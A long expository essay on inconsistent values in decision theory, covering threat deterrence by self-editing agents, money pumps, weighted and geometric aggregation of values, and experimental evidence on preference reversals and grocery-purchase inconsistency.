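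A victim with a preferential gap between paying and suffering the threatened harm can't rank the two, so it can refuse to pay without going against any of its preferences, which a victim that prefers to pay cannot do. But a victim that tends to pay when it has no preference might also pay a slightly larger demand, since a small increase does not give it a preference for refusing.

Values that change over time are a clearer weakness, because a policy of refusal deters only those who expect it to last. In the game above, the threatener expects to profit if he thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the victim will have changed its mind by the time he makes his demand. Values that are consistent at each moment may therefore fail to deter him if he expects them to change.

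Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, make a related argument about the reputation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. People often keep their word because breaking it would lose them the trust of others. An agent that can visibly edit its values has less to fear, since it can break a promise and then win back trust by making itself honest. Others will therefore put less weight on its reputation. They may also suspect that it has hidden some mechanism that will later restore its old values. The argument is about promises, but a threatener could have the same doubts about an agent that has promised itself never to pay, even though being able to edit its values makes that policy easier for the agent to adopt.

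### Values that deter threats

An agent can also deter threats by changing what it wants. Omohundro reports Shulman's idea of adding a desire to retaliate. The agent has to let its opponent see the new desire, and it must want revenge even when taking it sets back its other goals.

Suppose the agent in our game could punish the threatener afterwards, losing 2 itself and making him lose 6. With its original values it would not do so, because it would lose 2 and gain nothing. If it edits itself to count revenge as a gain of 3, it will retaliate even after paying. A threatener who can see the new value expects to collect 4 and lose 6, so he leaves the agent alone. The edit is good by the agent's original values as long as it deters threats. If a threatener goes ahead anyway, the agent pays 4 and then loses another 2 on revenge, which is a waste by its original values.

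Miller and colleagues suggest a more direct edit, in which the agent makes itself strongly dislike giving in to blackmail. In the game, this dislike would have to exceed 6 to make paying worse than suffering the harm. They also explain why the agent can't simply keep its old values and act as though it had the new ones. The edit helps because others can observe it and treat the agent differently. An agent with its old values would have reason to give in when blackmailed, and anyone who could read those values would know it.

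In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being rational, and known to be rational, is not always an advantage in a conflict. Schwarz gives the example of Donald, who would rather pay Stormy hush money than have his indiscretion exposed. He would be better off if she knew he was irrational enough to expose them both. Schwarz thinks Donald could get the same protection without being irrational if he were proud enough to prefer ruin for both of them to giving in. He would then refuse to pay even if he decided case by case.

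A proud or vengeful agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Its pride or vengefulness protects it because that preference is inconvenient for a threatener, who can count on the agent to act on it. Seeming erratic might not be enough. In the game, a threatener would still gain 1.5 on average by threatening a victim that tossed a coin to decide whether to pay.

Miller and colleagues note that a blackmailer could also publicly change its values so that others believed its threats. In the game, the threatener would only have to value carrying out a threat at more than 1. If he and the victim both edited themselves without knowing what the other had done, the victim would refuse his threat and he would carry it out, losing 1 while the victim lost 10. A similar problem can arise when two agents bargain over $100 and get nothing unless they agree. An agent that could not bear to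 take less than $80 would probably get at least that much from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would both get nothing.

Specifying what the agent should learn to dislike is also hard. Insisting on $80 out of $100 looks rather like blackmail, but a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something to get money. An agent with too broad a dislike of giving in might refuse to buy coffee, or to pay a possible enemy to become an ally.

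An agent might sometimes have to become less consistent to protect itself. Miller and colleagues discuss Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger threatens an astronomically large harm that the victim thinks the mugger almost certainly can't inflict. If the victim gives the threat a one in a trillion chance of being real and maximizes expected utility, it will give up 4 units of utility to avoid any harm greater than 4 trillion units. One remedy they suggest is for the agent to stop caring about the very unlikely events that such threats rely on.

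If the agent did this by ignoring all chances below some threshold, it would violate independence. Because it prefers an ordinary day to a catastrophe, independence requires it to prefer an ordinary day for certain to a one in a trillion chance of catastrophe and an ordinary day otherwise. If it ignored that chance, it would be indifferent between the two. It might reasonably accept this inconsistency to be safe from muggers, although it would also ignore real dangers that are just as unlikely.

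### Threats aimed at the values themselves

A man can't stop loving his children on command, so a blackmailer would gain nothing by ordering him to. An agent that can edit its own values could obey such an order. The mother who offered her child lunch in return for finding meat repulsive could instead have threatened to withhold all its meals. If the child believed her and thought going hungry was worse than never enjoying meat again, it would make the edit.

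Miller and colleagues give a more violent example. A villain with a device that reads values threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it cares about unless it adopts values he has chosen. Giving in may be the best option by the agent's present values. But if others know that it edits itself under pressure, they have a reason to make such threats. An agent that could never change its values would be safer from these threats, but it also couldn't become vengeful to protect itself.

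A series of such edits can make an agent work against what it originally valued. Miller and colleagues imagine one AGI that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as many thumbtacks. To form a reliable alliance, both change their values to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared values, the extra thumbtacks the three could make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AGI now wants to rid the world of paperclips. It judged each edit worthwhile by the values it had at the time, as Gandhi did with each pill, though it made the last edit under threat and not for payment.

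Miller and colleagues suggest that when the first AGI joined the alliance and gave itself a concern for thumbtacks, it could also have given itself an overwhelming aversion to any later edit that would be worse by its original values. It would then have refused to start hating paperclips. But this aversion could make it a less attractive ally, because the thumbtack maximizer would have less reason to trust it if its original love of paperclips could override its concern for thumbtacks in later edits.

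A stranger defence is to give hostile agents a harmless target. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies who will want to hurt it. Its original goal counts paperclips of any colour, but it visibly edits itself to be horrified by the creation of green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which produces more of what it originally wanted. The later self suffers for a goal it may no longer share, much as Erik would if his younger self sent him to a theme park at ninety.

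## Reasons to keep conflicting values, and ways to act on them

The first speaker in the opening conversation admits that inconsistent values can cost money, but still ranks breadth of perspective well above consistency. The speaker cares about both, but says the conflict between them bothers only the part that cares about consistency.

If an agent cares about breadth for its own sake, that preference needs no more defence than a love of friendship or music. It adds to *v*, the amount that an inconsistency is worth to the agent, so the agent should accept some risk of losses to traders. Those losses don't refute the preference, but the preference gives no reason to keep conflicting values to an agent that doesn't share it.

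A taste for consistency is in the same position. In *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the economist Robin Hanson says that people pick up most of their values hastily and should be willing to question them, for example by checking whether they fit together across different choices. The philosopher Agnes Callard replies that anyone who does this relies on valuing consistency and leaves that value unquestioned. She adds that finding a conflict does not tell us which side to give up. Someone who loves buying dresses may also want some space in her bedroom, and she could give up either wish. Hanson answers that we question beliefs in the same way, holding most of them fixed while we examine one. His answer defends checking for consistency, but it doesn't show that consistency should take priority when an agent also cares about breadth.

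Other arguments for breadth do not assume that the agent prefers it. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) grants that consistent moral beliefs help people to be clear, responsible and easy to understand, but argues that inconsistency is also a productive part of moral life. It could be productive by preserving a value that the agent currently regards as a mistake.

### Deleting a value too early

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, as everyone around him has taught him, that he is robbing Jim's owner and ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he blames this on weakness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. If Huck could have edited his values to agree with one another, he would probably have deleted his sympathy, and Jim would have gone back to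 slavery.

An agent like Huck does not know which of its conflicting values it will endorse once it has seen more of the world. If it deletes the wrong one, it may also be unable to correct the mistake, because its new values would give it no reason to restore the old one. Suppose it thinks there is a one in five chance that it would come to endorse a value it now considers a nuisance, and that having deleted the value would then be as bad as losing $1,000. Keeping the value is worth $200 to it, so it should tolerate the conflict if doing so costs less than $200.

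Callard thinks people improve their values more by deepening a concern they already have than by throwing values out. As that concern deepens, others fade into the background. An agent that has already cut its values down to a consistent set may have deleted the one it would have come to care about most.

But the same reasoning would also justify keeping bad values. It implies that a Huck with decent principles and a cruel streak should keep the cruelty in case he later approves of it. The chance of endorsing a value later matters only if the agent trusts the experience that would change its mind. The student faces this question of trust when she wonders whether a doctoral programme will educate her or ruin her standards.

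The argument also supports keeping a value more strongly than it supports staying inconsistent. Huck could have made his values consistent by keeping his sympathy but giving it too little weight to override his principles. He could still have changed his mind later, but too late to help Jim. Huck saved Jim because his sympathy overrode the principles he thought should outrank it.

Many inconsistencies are unlike Huck's. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo asked people sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. In a study of 500 people, 20.5% contradicted themselves when the order of the questions hid the connection, compared with 8% when the order made it easy to see. When people then saw all their answers together, those who had contradicted themselves were much more likely than the others to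 change an answer, and about 70% of the people who made changes moved towards consistency. The study was about beliefs, which have right answers, but some conflicts between values may also be oversights, and an agent that has never compared two of its values loses no perspective by noticing that they clash.

### Ambivalence and wholeheartedness

Patricia Greenspan (1980) imagined two friends who compete for the same prize. When one wins, the other is both glad and sorry. Each feeling fits the facts, because something good has happened to her friend and something bad to her. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, note that ethics, clinical psychology and self-help books often present emotional harmony as an ideal. They argue that ambivalence, which they define as unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes the appropriate response.

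If the loser edited herself to feel only gladness, she would no longer register her own loss. But she could also stop wanting the prize, and then gladness alone would fit. Mixed feelings therefore give her a reason to keep a feeling as long as she keeps the value behind it, but no reason to keep the value itself.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt is the best-known defender of the opposite ideal, which he called wholeheartedness. For Frankfurt, a person is ambivalent when he is divided about which of his desires he wants to win, not merely when his desires conflict. An addict who craves a drug can still be wholehearted if he is entirely on the side of his desire to resist it. Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will (quoted in Swindell 2010, *Ambivalence*). In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he compared it to holding contradictory beliefs, which are bound to fail because they cannot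 all be true. A divided will, he argued, defeats itself because it moves a person in opposite directions at once.

This resembles the second speaker's comparison with logic, but it applies only to someone who acts on both sides of the conflict. A man who is unsure whether he wants to keep caring so much about his career may still accept a promotion and do the new job well. He would defeat himself if he accepted it and then stopped showing up. In *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, Marino (2011) argues against Frankfurt that caring about things that conflict need not be irrational or self-defeating.

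*In praise of ambivalence* (Coates, 2023) goes further and claims that good agents will often be ambivalent. Coates argues that integrity and the other goods that critics think ambivalence threatens all depend on "normative competence", roughly the ability to recognize reasons and respond to them. Someone with this ability will often see strong reasons on both sides and feel drawn both ways.

A defender of Frankfurt can answer that seeing both sides is different from being divided between them. The son who went to his sick father regretted breaking his promise, but he didn't doubt which value he wanted to act on. Coates's argument works better for someone like the nurse, whose reasons leave the choice between her two posts open. If she edited herself to be wholehearted about the hospital, she would be surer than her reasons justify. She also has little need for the edit, since she can take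 either post and do it well without it.

### Exceptions that an agent can explain

A similar dispute has arisen over large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) treats consistency as a core requirement of ethical reasoning and finds it in three traditions. Duty-based ethics requires principles that apply to everyone, consequentialism requires a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics requires integrity of character. In all three traditions, an agent's moral commitments should not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations.

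In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues deny that consistency is always good. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes both justified and desirable. They would treat consistency as a norm that other reasons can override, provided that those reasons are recognizable and the model makes them transparent. They think that tests that simply reward consistency may do harm, and they sketch a test that allows justified exceptions.

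The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because a departure with a good reason is not arbitrary and may not even be inconsistent. Sen's dinner guest, who would not take the last apple, seemed inconsistent only until we knew his reason. A real exception would be a case where a model is right to answer the same question differently in the same circumstances. One candidate is a close moral dilemma that thousands of people put to the same model. If it always recommended the same side, it would push all of them in one direction. But that reason applies to an adviser with an enormous audience, not to an agent deciding only for itself.

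### Calling up a perspective when needed

The first speaker expected to care less about flexibility once values were easy to edit, just as people care less about doing logarithms in their heads now that they have calculators. This concession applies to flexibility as a skill, but someone who values breadth for its own sake might keep it anyway, as people still play chess even though computers play better.

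Even if flexibility is just a skill, it is harder to replace than mental arithmetic. A person who can't work out a logarithm still knows when she needs one and can use a calculator. But what people care about affects what they notice. Someone who has deleted her concern for animals could walk through a farm without noticing any reason to restore it. Using a calculator also doesn't change what a person wants, whereas editing values does. An agent that edits itself to care only about thrift, intending to restore its generosity later, may then decide not to because it considers generosity a waste of money.

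An agent that switches between perspectives could also lose money, as the agent with the painting did. Weighing thrift and generosity together can give it one steady ranking, whereas alternating between them avoids a conflict at any one time but makes its preferences inconsistent over time.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper considers what an agent who could easily change his priorities would be like. Amos ranks being honest, being entertaining and being tactful in a circle. If he changes his mind between choices, his ranking could still be consistent at each moment, but Piper argues that an agent who could alter his main priorities so easily would gain transitivity "at the price of psychological consistency". A second character, Clyde, reorders all of his priorities at every choice. He can remember his earlier rankings, but he has no lasting goals that would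 make them matter to him. Piper concludes that he would be little more than an enduring physical object that keeps changing its mind.

The concession is more persuasive if the agent can reliably undo the change. Suppose it could leave a copy of its old values with somebody it trusted, who would restore them on a fixed date whatever the agent wanted by then. Deleting a value would then be much less risky, and Huck's case would be a weaker reason to put up with a conflict.

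### Whether breadth requires inconsistency

These arguments mostly support having several values, and several values can produce a consistent ranking, depending on how the agent combines them. The tenant's three flats illustrate this if each flat gets 3 points for coming first on a criterion, 2 for second and 1 for third.

| | Rent | Space | Journey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
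| Flat B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Flat C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the tenant gives rent, space and journey one vote each, the original circle returns. If the tenant adds up the points instead, the flats tie and there is no circle. Unequal weights can break the tie. For example, with weights of 50% on rent, 30% on space and 20% on the journey, A scores 2.2, B scores 2.1 and C scores 1.7. No weights can produce a circle, because each flat gets a single score and numbers always have an order.

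Majority voting produces the circle because it ignores the size of each lead. Flat B's two-place lead over flat A on space counts for no more than A's one-place lead on rent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit's *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* shows that even a very demanding version of the rule can produce a circle. This can happen with twelve options and twelve equally important counts, even if the agent always chooses an option that is better on at least eleven counts.

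Bar-Hillel and Margalit nevertheless defend circular choices in some circumstances. Comparing two options one criterion at a time is often easier than putting an overall value on each, and an agent may reasonably accept an occasional circular choice if avoiding it would be worse. Adding up the values also gives the tenant no grounds for choosing when the flats' totals tie. A majority vote across the criteria at least provides a justification, which can matter to someone who has to defend a decision to others.

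They also discuss circular preferences that only look like a fault. In an example from C. R. Blyth, runner A usually beats runner B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A gambler who always backs the likelier winner will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. But if she has backed A against B and a trader offers to move her bet to C for a fee, she will refuse, because C isn't in that race. A bet on A to beat B is a different option from a bet on A to beat C, and she can rank all such bets by her chance of winning.

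### Students who chose by majority

May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that people who judge by several criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. In his experiment, 62 college students chose among three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
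| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Seventeen of the students made circular choices. All seventeen chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the same choices someone would make by picking the candidate who won on more criteria in each pair. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence.

Seventeen circles is about as many as chance would produce. A student who chose by tossing a coin would have a one in four chance of producing a circle, so 62 such students would produce fifteen or sixteen on average. But those circles would run in both directions, and the chance of seventeen all running the same way would be 1 in 65,536.

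Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, reports that some critics blamed May's result on his not letting the students say they were indifferent. Moscati also describes a test, published in 1957, in which the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of thirteen. Rose repeated the test two months later. He counted 341 circles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur, and the rest involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together. Rose attributed the circles to carelessness and random choices between crimes that seemed equally serious.

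The seventeen circular preferences in May's study all ran in the same direction, which carelessness does not explain. Indifference might explain it, if those students thought the candidates were about equal overall and broke the tie by counting the criteria on which each was better.

Later experiments have found circular preferences in some settings but not in others. In *Transitive mate preferences*, people chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and four models that assume transitive preferences fitted their choices better than four that allow circles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries that might produce circular preferences and found that circular choices could be the most common pattern.

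Most of May's students saw the same three criteria as the seventeen and still ranked consistently, so caring about several things doesn't usually make people's preferences circular. However, some of the 21 who ranked by intelligence may have been consistent because they ignored looks and wealth.

### Adding with weights

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, on certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine several scales of value. He was writing about the preferences of different people, but we can put an agent's perspectives in their place. The theorem then assumes that:

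- each perspective ranks gambles as expected utility theory requires, using the same probabilities as the others;
- the agent as a whole also ranks gambles as the theory requires;
- if two options are equally good from every perspective, the agent is indifferent between them.

An example shows why these assumptions lead to addition. Suppose option X scores 1 for thrift and 0 for generosity, Y scores 0 for thrift and 1 for generosity, and Z scores one half for both. By either value, Z is as good as a coin toss between X and Y, so the agent must be indifferent between Z and the toss. An agent that follows expected utility theory values the toss at the average of X and Y, so it must value Z at that average too. The same reasoning applied to other gambles leaves a weighted sum as the only way to combine the scores.

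An agent that adds its values together in this way keeps all of them, and even a minor one can decide a close choice. Its preferences satisfy the four axioms, so no money pump that relies on fixed preferences can exploit it.

Combining values in a weighted sum gives up any preference for balance for its own sake. Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week to divide between the piano and running, and each hour of either is as valuable as the one before. If the piano has 60% of the weight, she maximizes the sum by spending all ten hours on it. If the weights are equal, she is indifferent between every division. In practice, this may not matter much, because the tenth hour at the piano is usually worth less than the first, so doing some of each will often give the highest sum.

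Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights or how to compare a point on one scale with a point on another. If the tenant scored rent out of 30 instead of 3 and gave the scores equal weight, flat A would win with 33 points to B's 24 and C's 15. Somebody has to decide how much lower rent matters compared with a bigger kitchen, and an agent may want several values partly because it has not decided this.

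### A parliament of perspectives

An agent that does not want to fix its weights in advance could make decisions through bargaining among its perspectives. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a method, which he had worked on with Toby Ord, for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The method is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates make deals and vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But they act as if an option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, so that a theory with 51% of the seats does not get its way on everything.

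A self-editing agent could give the seats to its values instead. *The Divided Self: An Intrapersonal Politics*, a 1990 dissertation, had already compared a mind to a political body. It argues that parts of a self can interact much as people do. It classifies the forms this interaction can take in order to assess both the traditional preference for inner harmony and more recent preferences for discord.

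Bargaining lets a value prevail where it matters most. A man whose seats are divided between family and friendship might always visit his father when his father is ill and, in return, spend every other Saturday with his friends. The two values stay separate, so he can strike a new deal when his situation changes. But he has no fixed ranking, and the outcome may depend on the order of the votes, as the candidate's contract depended on the order of the dean's offers.

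A parliament that decides every exchange by simple majority can also be exploited. It would vote to pay for every move around the tenant's circle of flats, although refusing every offer would be better from all three perspectives. It could prevent this by agreeing on a whole plan at the start, but only if it then followed the plan instead of voting again at each offer. Requiring unanimity would also prevent the loss, but it would block many useful exchanges, as the vetoes did for John and David.

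### Multiplying instead of adding

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) collects techniques that maximize a different kind of average, the geometric average. The agent raises each perspective's score to the power of that perspective's weight and multiplies the results, rather than adding the scores. With three equally weighted perspectives, this is the cube root of the product of the three scores. *The Geometric Expectation* connects the idea to Nash bargaining, in which people choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. It describes this as taking a geometric average over one's uncertainty about which of those people one is.

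The woman with ten free hours would now spend six at the piano and four running, in proportion to her weights. An option scores zero overall if it scores zero from any perspective, so she will not neglect one completely if she can avoid it. Multiplying also removes the need for a common scale. Scoring rent out of 30 multiplies every flat's product by ten and does not change their order.

The method depends on where each scale starts. The scores for each of the three flats multiply to 6, so each flat has a geometric average of about 1.82. If the tenant draws lots with an equal chance of each flat, the expected score is 2 from every perspective, so the geometric average is also 2. The tenant would therefore rather draw lots than have any particular flat. If we add 10 to every score, each flat averages about 11.97 and the draw averages 12, so drawing lots has almost no advantage.

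An agent that follows expected utility theory can't prefer a gamble to all of its possible results. *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern) rejects the independence axiom to allow such preferences. Flats A and B both have a geometric average of 1.82, so independence requires the tenant to be indifferent between flat B and a coin toss between A and B. But the toss has expected scores of 2.5, 2 and 1.5, which give a geometric average of about 1.96, so the tenant prefers the toss and violates independence.

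Many people have found such a preference attractive. The economist Mark Machina (1989) imagined a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child argues that the mother should toss again because, by her own account, she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to the winner. Piper quotes a similar remark by McClennen about Clyde, who tosses a coin because he has no other basis for choosing. Once the coin has landed, his decision to rely on it is "history", and McClennen suggests that perhaps he should toss it again.

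A trader could exploit the tenant. Suppose the draw gives the tenant flat A, which is worth 1.82, and the trader offers a new draw for a fee that lowers every score by 0.1. The new draw is worth 1.9, so the tenant pays. Once that draw produces a flat, the trader can make the same offer again. A tenant who looks ahead can still lose money. Before the first draw, the tenant foresees paying for a second, which makes the prospect worth 1.9 instead of 2. If the trader offers to cancel the second draw for a fee of 0.05, the tenant will accept, because 1.95 is better than 1.9.

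The mother can reasonably tell the child who lost that both children have already had a fair chance. The tenant can likewise refuse a second draw because all three perspectives had their chance in the first. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that the method lets the parties agree on a policy, which is a set of probabilities for different actions, rather than only on a single action. If the tenant judges every choice as part of that policy, the trader gets nothing. But the tenant must then consider results that can no longer happen, which Gustafsson's premise about past options forbids.

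*Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* weighs the risk of exploitation against the appeal of Nash bargaining, which often recommends drawing lots. An agent that wants to balance its values this way and keep its money must be able to stick to a policy after the lottery has gone against one of those values. If it can't trust itself to do so, it would be safer adding up the scores its values give each option.

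## What inconsistency costs in practice

If inconsistent values rarely lead to large losses, the risk of a Dutch book gives an agent little practical reason to change them, even if they are irrational. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that several kinds of inconsistency lead to losses.

| Inconsistency | Where they looked | Studies that measured a cost |
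|---|---|---|
| Circular choices | 107 articles | none |
| Choosing one bet but putting a higher price on another | 1,036 articles | four |
| Answering differently when the same facts come in different words | 11 articles, a survey of the field and 237 articles that cited it | a few on negotiation, indirectly |
| Switching between two options when a third becomes available | 200 articles | none |

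None of the 107 articles described anyone whom a trader had repeatedly exploited. In October 2011, Arkes and colleagues asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Members proposed ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people bet on two events both happening when betting on just one of them would have given them a better chance of winning. The money was imaginary, though an earlier experiment with real payoffs had a similar result.

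A critic can answer that only four of the 1,036 articles on bets and prices tested whether the inconsistency cost people anything. Arkes and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or tested for them, found nothing and failed to get the result published. The search for people whom traders had exploited continually would also miss one-time losses, such as the $20 that the dean's upfront scheme takes from the candidate.

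The same article gives an example in which inconsistency seriously harms someone else. In an experiment with realistic rape cases, 45% of the judges and other legal professionals found the defendant guilty when they read the DNA evidence as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when they read equivalent evidence as numbers of people. Arkes and colleagues use the example to show that consistency can serve a purpose, in this case equal treatment by the courts. But it also shows that we can miss the main victim if we look only for losses to the inconsistent person.

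They also cite an experiment with more than 800 people. After allowing for attitudes to risk, those who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who did not. But someone who consistently prefers a small payment now to a larger one later will earn less without having made a mistake. In another study, of 125 academics, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening was not correlated with how accurate those beliefs were. That is a good reason for a man considering a test to worry more about accuracy, but the study did not examine what would happen if someone traded against a person with inconsistent beliefs.

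Becoming consistent also takes work. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs and 4,498,500 pairs to check. At one second a pair, that would take about 156 eight-hour working days, not the more than six years that Arkes and colleagues give. An agent that could check a million pairs a second would finish in under five seconds, so this obstacle mainly affects humans. But checking pairs would not reveal the candidate's circular preferences, because any two of the three are compatible.

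### Trading against people's prices

All four studies that measured a cost concerned preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they rejected. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview with a student who had repeatedly done this with two bets.

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | His latest price |
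|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36, 1,600 points | 25/36, 150 points | 385 points | 550 points |
| Bet B | 35/36, 400 points | 1/36, 100 points | 386 points | 400 points |

A man Lichtenstein questioned chose bet B every time because he was almost sure to win it. She asked him to imagine three trades in which he bought bet A from her for 550 points, exchanged it for bet B, and sold bet B back to her for 401 points. He agreed to every step and ended up 149 points poorer, with neither bet.

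The student noticed the loss immediately but found it hard to say what he would change. To stop the trades by changing one price, he would have had to value bet A at no more than 399 points, and he thought it was worth more. He also did not think he would be happier playing bet A. Like the driver who had to decide which city to stop preferring, he could see that his answers were inconsistent, but he still agreed with each of them.

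In trades like these, the trader's profit is roughly the gap between the two prices. If someone prices one lottery ticket at $5 and another at $3 but prefers the $3 ticket, a trader can sell them the first ticket for $5 and then trade them the second for it. The trader then buys the second ticket back for $3, making $2 each time.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) made participants carry out the losing trades that their answers implied. According to Arkes and colleagues, the number of preference reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups that faced at most two such trades, and from 55 to 1 after three trades in a group with no limit. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth.

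Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found a different result in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Reversals were already uncommon, and the trades did not make them less frequent, but the average cost of each one fell by 39%. Since the cost depends on the gap between the prices, people had presumably moved their prices closer together without fully removing the inconsistency.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that Chu and Chu's participants, having learned to avoid exploitation, also avoided it on bets they had not seen before. Cherry and Shogren found in 2007 that people could learn this from made-up money pumps, without losing real money.

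Arkes and colleagues find these results reassuring, because people quickly stop losing money. A defender of the money-pump argument could reply that they stopped by becoming more consistent, as the argument says they should. Both are right about the experiments. The participants' losses were small enough to learn from, which favours fixing inconsistencies after they cause a loss when each loss is small.

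It is less clear that the participants changed anything they valued. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that circular preferences do not adequately explain such reversals. The main cause is that people respond differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them, and in particular overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. In the 2003 experiment, participants learned mainly to lower their prices for these bets. Correcting a price is much easier than ceasing to care about a friend or a career. These experiments therefore show how quickly people correct their prices, not how readily an agent would edit its values if it could.

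### Markets where nobody collects

Loomes and colleagues tested whether people also correct themselves when nobody trades against their inconsistencies. In their experiment, 175 students took part in repeated auctions for two bets: a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4. After each round, the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the bets, and the researchers compared that choice with the prices each student had given in the first and last rounds.

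| Selling prices compared with final choice | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the £4 bet, priced the £18 bet higher | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose the £18 bet, priced the £4 bet higher | 10 students | 19 students |
| Total reversals | 59 | 61 |

Reversals became a little less one-sided but no less common. With buying prices, the total number of reversals rose from 49 to 53. The auctions did reduce another inconsistency, the gap between what students would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it.

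Other experiments have found that reversals decline even when people make no losing trades. Loomes and colleagues think some of this decline may come from people copying the prices they have just seen. But in *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-analysed existing experiments and found that choices and prices agree better when people have a financial reason to state their true prices. Incentives can therefore reduce the inconsistency even when no trader exploits it, but ordinary market experience does not reliably do so.

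Loomes and colleagues point out that people seldom meet an open money pump outside a confidence trick. They suspect that simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, protect people from such tricks more often than consistent preferences do. Someone who follows such a rule can keep their money even if their preferences are inconsistent. But the rule would not protect them from a trader they had approached themselves, such as a shop they visit every week.

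### What a trader could take from shoppers

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimated how much money a trader could take from people who buy groceries inconsistently. They assume that a shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost less prefers the one she bought. A small example with two goods shows how these inferred preferences can contradict each other.

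| | Coffee, per packet | Cereal, per packet | What she buys | What she pays | Price of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2 | $1 | 7 coffee, 6 cereal | $20 | $19 |
| April | $1 | $2 | 6 coffee, 7 cereal | $20 | $19 |

In March she passes up April's basket although it is cheaper, and in April she passes up March's. A trader who could buy each basket at the other month's prices would pay $38 for the two and sell them to her for $40. The money pump index is his profit as a share of her spending, which here is $2 out of $40, or 5%. In general, if she buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x′* at prices *p′*, the index is

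[*p* · (*x* − *x′*) + *p′* · (*x′* − *x*)] / (*p* · *x* + *p′* · *x′*),

where *p* · *x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*. Longer circles add further terms of the same kind.

Echenique and colleagues used checkout data from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city, collected between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the food purchases of 494 households into 26 four-week periods. They found inconsistent purchases in 396 households, with an average index of about 6%, or $12.80 on the average monthly food bill of $213.

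The 6% applies only to the months in which a household's purchases were inconsistent. The median household had two inconsistent pairs of months out of 325. A trader who took 6% of two months' spending for each inconsistent pair would make about $50 over the two years, less than 1% of a food bill of roughly $5,500. A household that put more than $50 worth of effort into making its shopping consistent would probably end up worse off.

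Some of the apparent inconsistency may not be real. The stores recorded shelf prices, but shoppers sometimes paid less with coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that pricing errors of this size could account for all the violations, so they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. Their test was conservative, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were too big to explain this way.

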